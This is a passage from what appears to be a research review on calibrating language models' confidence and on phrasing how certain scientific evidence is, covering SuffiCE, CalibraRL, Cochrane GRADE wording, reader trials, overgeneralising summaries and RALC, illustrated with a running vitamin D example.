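| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Rescaling alone gives about two-thirds or more of the reduction in error, so a developer who only wants better average calibration could settle for rescaling. SuffiCE's main advantage is that its confidence tracks the evidence more closely. On MuSiQue questions whose steps form a chain, the model's confidence before training averaged 71 percent when it had the first two paragraphs but not the last, although it was right only 6 percent of the time. SuffiCE lowered average confidence to 16 percent. Free-text retrieval often leaves out a needed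 passage in the same way.

The answering model stayed the same throughout, so all of this improvement comes from better estimates of its success. Better estimates help when the model answers selectively. When it answered only the half of the medical exam cases in which it was most confident, it got 74 percent right with SuffiCE and 65 percent with its untrained confidence. A separate model can also supply the estimate. A trained Qwen3.8 27B predicted Kimi K2.6's success about as well as a trained Kimi did.

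Varying the evidence during training was important. Qwen3.5 9B did worse on every measure when Li and colleagues trained it for the same number of steps on only complete cases.

The skill transferred poorly, however. After training on exam cases, Qwen3.5 9B became better at ranking real hospital cases by how likely it was to get them right, but the error in its confidence rose from 0.124 to 0.167. It was right on 50 percent of the exam cases and 81 percent of the hospital cases, so it had probably learned to be too unconfident for the hospital cases. An assistant that answers questions on every subject would need training on a much wider mix of questions.

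The experiments also varied which evidence was available but not its quality. The paragraphs that didn't help were merely irrelevant, and the test results in the medical cases were never false. It is unknown whether SuffiCE would lower a model's confidence after the model read a badly run trial.

### Rewarding calibrated answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer from five retrieved Wikipedia passages or to reply "I don't know". The reward for an answer is

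r = 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence c is the average probability that the model gave to each token of its answer, so the model doesn't state it. A wrong answer at 90 percent confidence earns −1.41, and a wrong answer at 30 percent earns −1.05. Lower confidence reduces the penalty but can never make a wrong answer pay.

The reward for "I don't know" depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. Suppose the model answers in six other attempts and gets one right. With no prior assumption about its accuracy, there is a 94 percent probability that its true accuracy on this question is below one half, and the reward for "I don't know" is 0.44. If it gets five of the six right, the reward is −0.44.

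Averaged over both models and three sets of general-knowledge questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.24. But much of this drop could come from higher accuracy, because the calculation includes only questions the model chose to answer. Compared with prompting the same model to answer only when confident, accuracy on those questions rose by more than the calibration error fell in four of the six combinations of model and question set.

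The figures for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, show what changed:

| Share of all questions | Prompted only | After CalibraRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Wrong | 36.6% | 12.1% |
| "I don't know" | 36.0% | 61.4% |

The model got no more questions right, but it learned to decline many of those it would have got wrong, which benefits users. Its confidence in the questions it did answer was still too far from its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.19. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the confidence penalty, and its accuracy on answered questions was only about one point lower on average. They compared the two versions on accuracy and abstention but not on calibration, so the penalty's effect on calibration is unclear.

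CalibraRL used the same passages for a question throughout training, so, unlike SuffiCE, it gave the model no practice in changing its confidence as evidence arrived. It also did not train the model to judge the passages, although such training improved calibration most in *NOVA*.

### Confidence in an answer is not support for a claim

SuffiCE and CalibraRL both train a model's confidence that its own answer is correct, but neither trains the model to report how well research supports a claim.

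The difference matters most for yes-or-no questions. If the answer key lists "no" for "Does vitamin D prevent respiratory infections?", a model that always answers "no" is right every time, so both methods would push its confidence towards 100 percent, even though the evidence is only moderate and a small benefit remains possible. The model would be perfectly calibrated against the key but mislead anyone who took its confidence as a summary of the research.

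The experiments with tags change which statements a model accepts, and the "facts" tag trains it to state them as its own knowledge, but they don't train either kind of certainty. The training that Igoe and colleagues used on biological hypotheses comes closer to measuring support, because it rewarded accurate estimates of the probability that a hypothesis was true, given results from related experiments.

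Researchers could adapt SuffiCE by using the experts' grade as the correct answer and varying which parts of the record the model receives. The climate claims that Koneru and colleagues collected are already divided into suitable parts. The model would learn to give a grade and, separately, its confidence that the grade is right. If it received only the 2025 vitamin D abstract, which omits the GRADE level, it should request the full paper before naming a level.

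## How should an assistant put a grade into words, and what do readers take from it?

Even if a model has the right grade, the certainty can change when the model puts that grade into a sentence and when a reader interprets the sentence. Medical reviewers have the same problem, and an assistant could borrow one of their solutions, Cochrane's standard phrases.

### A phrase for each grade

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, built sentences from two ingredients, the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. A reviewer looks up both and picks from a short list. Here are some of the options for a treatment X that might reduce infections:

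| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces infections slightly | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces infections slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce infections slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
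| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

The Cochrane Handbook now includes the template, according to *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions*. Reviewers judge the size of the effect from the best estimate and ignore the confidence interval at this step, because the grade already accounts for it.

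For vitamin D, changing the threshold changes both the grade and the wording. With a threshold of 20 fewer infections per 1,000 people and a moderate grade, the sentence is "vitamin D probably results in little to no difference in respiratory infections". With a threshold of 10 and a low grade, it is "vitamin D may reduce respiratory infections slightly". An assistant can't choose between these sentences without knowing the threshold.

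Once someone has settled the size of the effect and the grade, choosing the phrase is mechanical. GRADEpro, a program for making evidence tables, generates an editable sentence from them. An assistant could look up the phrase in a similar way instead of leaving the wording to the model.

The phrases come from workshops and a survey of 110 people who produce or use reviews, most of them specialists in review methods. The survey asked which sentences were acceptable, so it doesn't show what ordinary readers understand by them. Even the specialists had trouble with the wording for low certainty. Some pointed out that "may" could mean "may or may not", and 57 percent rejected "suggests", although "the evidence suggests" is on the final list.

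Cochrane lists "likely" as an alternative to "probably" for moderate certainty, with no number attached, whereas in IPCC reports it means a probability of at least 66 percent. An assistant that followed both conventions would use the word in two senses, and few users would notice.

A simple remedy, from older Cochrane Kidney and Transplant guidance (2017), is to put the grade in brackets after the sentence, as in "(high certainty evidence)". This also lets software recover the grade. The words alone may not be enough, because Santesso and colleagues allow reviewers with a borderline grade to choose a phrase for either adjacent grade.

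### What readers take from the wording

Two randomised trials tested such phrases on the public. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, gave people in the United States and Norway a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Some summaries described the uncertainty in GRADE's language, some in plainer language, and some not at all. Half of them also gave a margin of error. The table shows how many readers correctly judged how sure they could be about the benefit, among those who saw no margin of error:

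| Wording | United States | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No statement of uncertainty | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Readers also had to judge whether enough was known to be sure about the effects. With both countries combined, plain language about doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 2.05, interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE language was inconclusive (1.34, interval 0.79 to 2.28). The two intervals overlap so much that the trials don't establish that either wording is better than the other, although Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language helped and GRADE language did not. The trials show more clearly that many readers answered incorrectly whatever the wording, even though the analysis left out people who rushed or failed attention checks.

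Adding figures was of limited help. Readers had to choose which of four statements best matched the precision of the result. Between 21 and 36 percent chose correctly when the summary gave the margin of error, compared with at most 4 percent when it didn't. But random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, so most readers evidently couldn't use the margin. The trials also didn't measure whether the figures brought readers' interpretations closer together.

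People often disagree even about which of two sentences sounds more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts this way. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So no wording will convey exactly the same certainty to everyone.

Explaining the grades may not be enough to help readers understand them. In *Facilitating evidence uptake*, which tested summaries for public-health decision-makers, the explanations of GRADE didn't help participants interpret the results, often because participants didn't know the term "effect estimate". A participant in *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats* warned that people can take "very low certainty" to mean that a treatment doesn't work.

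Leaving the grade out can also mislead readers. Holst and colleagues describe an earlier pair of trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was good unless something indicated otherwise. Telling them the quality was low reduced their trust, their belief that the treatment worked and their willingness to use it. A short label can therefore correct a false impression, but an assistant should add that weak evidence leaves the question open.

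For vitamin D, an assistant could say: "Supplements probably make little difference to most people's risk of infection. In trials, they prevented about 15 infections per 1,000 people, and the true number could be zero." The first sentence gives the conclusion to readers who will ignore the numbers.

### Summaries that say more than the paper

Models often broaden a claim when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had many more:

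| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested, and raised them for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote with summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

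Some of these changes matter a lot. One trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo. Other changes, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with", are nearly harmless, so the percentages overstate how often readers would be misled.

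Cochrane's phrases are also general statements in the present tense, so this method would count them as broad. But Cochrane's reviewers have graded a whole body of evidence for the general claim, whereas one trial mainly shows what happened to its participants. An assistant could write "vitamin D probably makes little difference" only when it has a grade for that claim, and use the past tense when it reports a single study.

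### Do newer models keep the certainty of the original?

Belem and colleagues tested more recent models on a narrower question, which is whether a rewritten text sounds as certain as the original. GPT-5.4 mini compared each pair without being told which was the original, and did so twice with the order reversed. Its judgements matched the human consensus better than the average person's did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). These are the results for the largest model tested from each company:

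| Model | Science findings rewritten as news: more certain | Less certain | Radiology findings paraphrased: more certain | Less certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

The models usually strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite when writing news. An assistant that tends to weaken claims could also fail to convey the evidence, by making a well-supported finding sound tentative.

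Repeated paraphrasing can inflate certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology findings after one paraphrase, and of 40 percent after paraphrasing its own output four more times. Claim records could have the same problem, because one model might extract a claim, another might shorten it and a third might answer the user. Each should work from the original sentence.

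Instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told five models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. The share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. For paraphrases of science findings, it fell from 51 to 40 percent. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so they roughly balanced out on average, although many individual sentences still misstated the certainty.

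There is no safe setting for randomness either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased changes in certainty. The two teams measured different things and mostly tested different models, so a developer would have to test the setting on their own task.

### Choosing a phrase to match a number

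A model can also hedge too little or too much when it answers in its own words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tried to control this by choosing the hedge outside the model. Their method, RALC, has four steps:

1. Get a confidence signal. In the version that worked best, the model answers a question 20 times and software groups the answers by meaning. If 16 of them agree, the signal has a mean of 0.8.
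2. Correct the signal with a formula fitted to questions with known answers.
3. Search a list of phrases for those that convey the corrected level.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using these phrases.

The formula is the Platt scaling that SuffiCE was compared with earlier. It turns the mean μ into

μ′ = σ(w · log(μ / (1 − μ)) + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and w and b come from the fitting. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.3, a signal of 0.8 would become 0.60, because answers with that much agreement had been right less often than the agreement implied.

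To make the list, a model put each phrase into 20 sentences, and three small models each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, using human ratings of similar phrases as a guide. Each phrase's scores, up to 180 of them, give it an average and a spread. The spread distinguishes a phrase whose scores vary widely from one with the same average and consistent scores. RALC shortlists the 30 phrases with the closest averages, then picks the five whose spread also fits best.

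Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open-weight models, from Mistral 7B to Gemma 4 31B, and compared it with a plain instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table gives averages over the five models. The last two columns show the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing:

| Questions | Calibration error, ordinary answers | Told to hedge | RALC | Right sounds surer, told to hedge | RALC |
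| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 57% | 64% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 52% | 59% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 63% | 66% |

The instruction barely changed calibration on two of the three sets, while RALC cut the calibration error by 45 to 59 percent. Much of that reduction comes from answers sounding less sure overall. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the models' average accuracy, would also have made the error small. The last two columns better measure whether the wording helps a reader tell good answers from bad ones, and they show modest gains.

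No human readers judged the rewritten answers. The same three models scored both the phrases and the results, so the test partly measures how consistent their scoring is. But their scores correlated strongly (0.85) with human ratings on a separate set of statements, which makes the result more believable.

Like SuffiCE, RALC deals with confidence in an answer rather than the strength of the evidence, so it could attach "without a doubt" to a claim with only moderate support. In a claim record, the stored grade should determine the phrase, as in Cochrane's table. RALC could supply a separate statement of how sure the assistant is that it found the right grade.

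### A rule against strengthening claims

Hongmin Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes a rule for rewording scientific claims: a new version may be weaker than the original, but it may not be stronger unless there is new evidence. Li's paper is conceptual and doesn't test the rule on models or readers. In simplified form, the permitted rewording of a claim C, given evidence E, is

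the strongest claim in {claims no stronger than C} ∩ {claims that E supports}

Taking the strongest one prevents an assistant from playing safe by reducing every claim to "more research is needed". Strength includes scope as well as confidence, so dropping "in adults" or "over 26 weeks" makes a claim stronger even if "probably" stays. Applied to three sentences about vitamin D, with the 2025 analysis as the evidence, the rule gives these results:

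| Starting sentence | Permitted version |
| --- | --- |
| "Vitamin D prevents respiratory infections." | "In 40 pooled trials, people given vitamin D had slightly lower odds of infection, but the true effect could be zero." |
| "Vitamin D probably makes little or no difference to most people's risk." | The same sentence, if differences below 20 per 1,000 are trivial. Removing "probably" or "most people's" would break the rule. |
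| "Nobody knows whether vitamin D affects respiratory infections." | No stronger version, although the trials support one. |

The rule works well for the middle sentence, where the danger is losing a qualifier, but the other two show its limits. "Probably little or no difference" is a separate claim from "prevents infections", not a weaker form of it, so it needs its own support. If a curator has understated the evidence, the rule keeps the understatement. An assistant should therefore apply the rule when rewording a sound record, and return to the evidence when the record looks wrong.

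Li also distinguishes what a sentence literally claims from what its setting implies. Suppose a user asks whether vitamin D prevents colds and the assistant replies, "Yes, it may reduce infections slightly." Low-certainty evidence can justify "may reduce infections slightly," but the "yes" suggests much more. Li recommends saying which stronger claim the evidence doesn't support, as well as which claim it does. Here the assistant could add that the trials don't show a worthwhile benefit for most people.

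Software could partly enforce the rule by comparing each rewrite with its source, as Belem and colleagues' judge does, and rejecting any that sounds more certain than the source. They suggest such a filter but haven't tested it. It would also need to check scope, since a rewrite can sound as cautious as its source while applying the claim to many more people.

### Trust, citations and constant hedging

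Better wording is useful only if it leads people to rely more on good answers and less on bad ones. Belem and colleagues cite research linking confident AI answers to larger changes in belief and to overreliance. This suggests that readers respond to the tone of an answer, so writing "is" when the evidence only supports "may" can do harm. More hedging isn't always better, because a reader who discounts every answer equally also discounts the correct ones.

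Hedging on everything gives a reader nothing to act on. With the plain instruction to hedge, a right answer on SQuAD 2.0 sounded more confident than a wrong one only 52 percent of the time, so a reader who learned to ignore those hedges would have lost almost nothing. But that reader would also miss a hedge that matters, such as one added because the vitamin D grade has fallen from high to moderate. An assistant should therefore state strong findings plainly, including those of no effect, and keep "may" for weak evidence.

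Citations can also mislead by making an answer look checked when nobody has checked it. In Kim, Sohn and colleagues' medical experiment, most of the retrieved passages that models cited were irrelevant, so a link alone is a poor reason to trust an answer. Even an accurate link to the 2017 vitamin D paper would make an outdated grade look authoritative.

The assistant can place the supporting sentence, its date and the grade next to the claim, so that readers can check it without searching a whole paper. For vitamin D, the note might read "moderate certainty, 2025 analysis of 40 trials; small unfavourable trials may be missing". Researchers could plant a wrong grade or an irrelevant quotation in some answers and measure how many readers notice. They could also measure whether readers who miss the error are more confident than readers who saw no citation.
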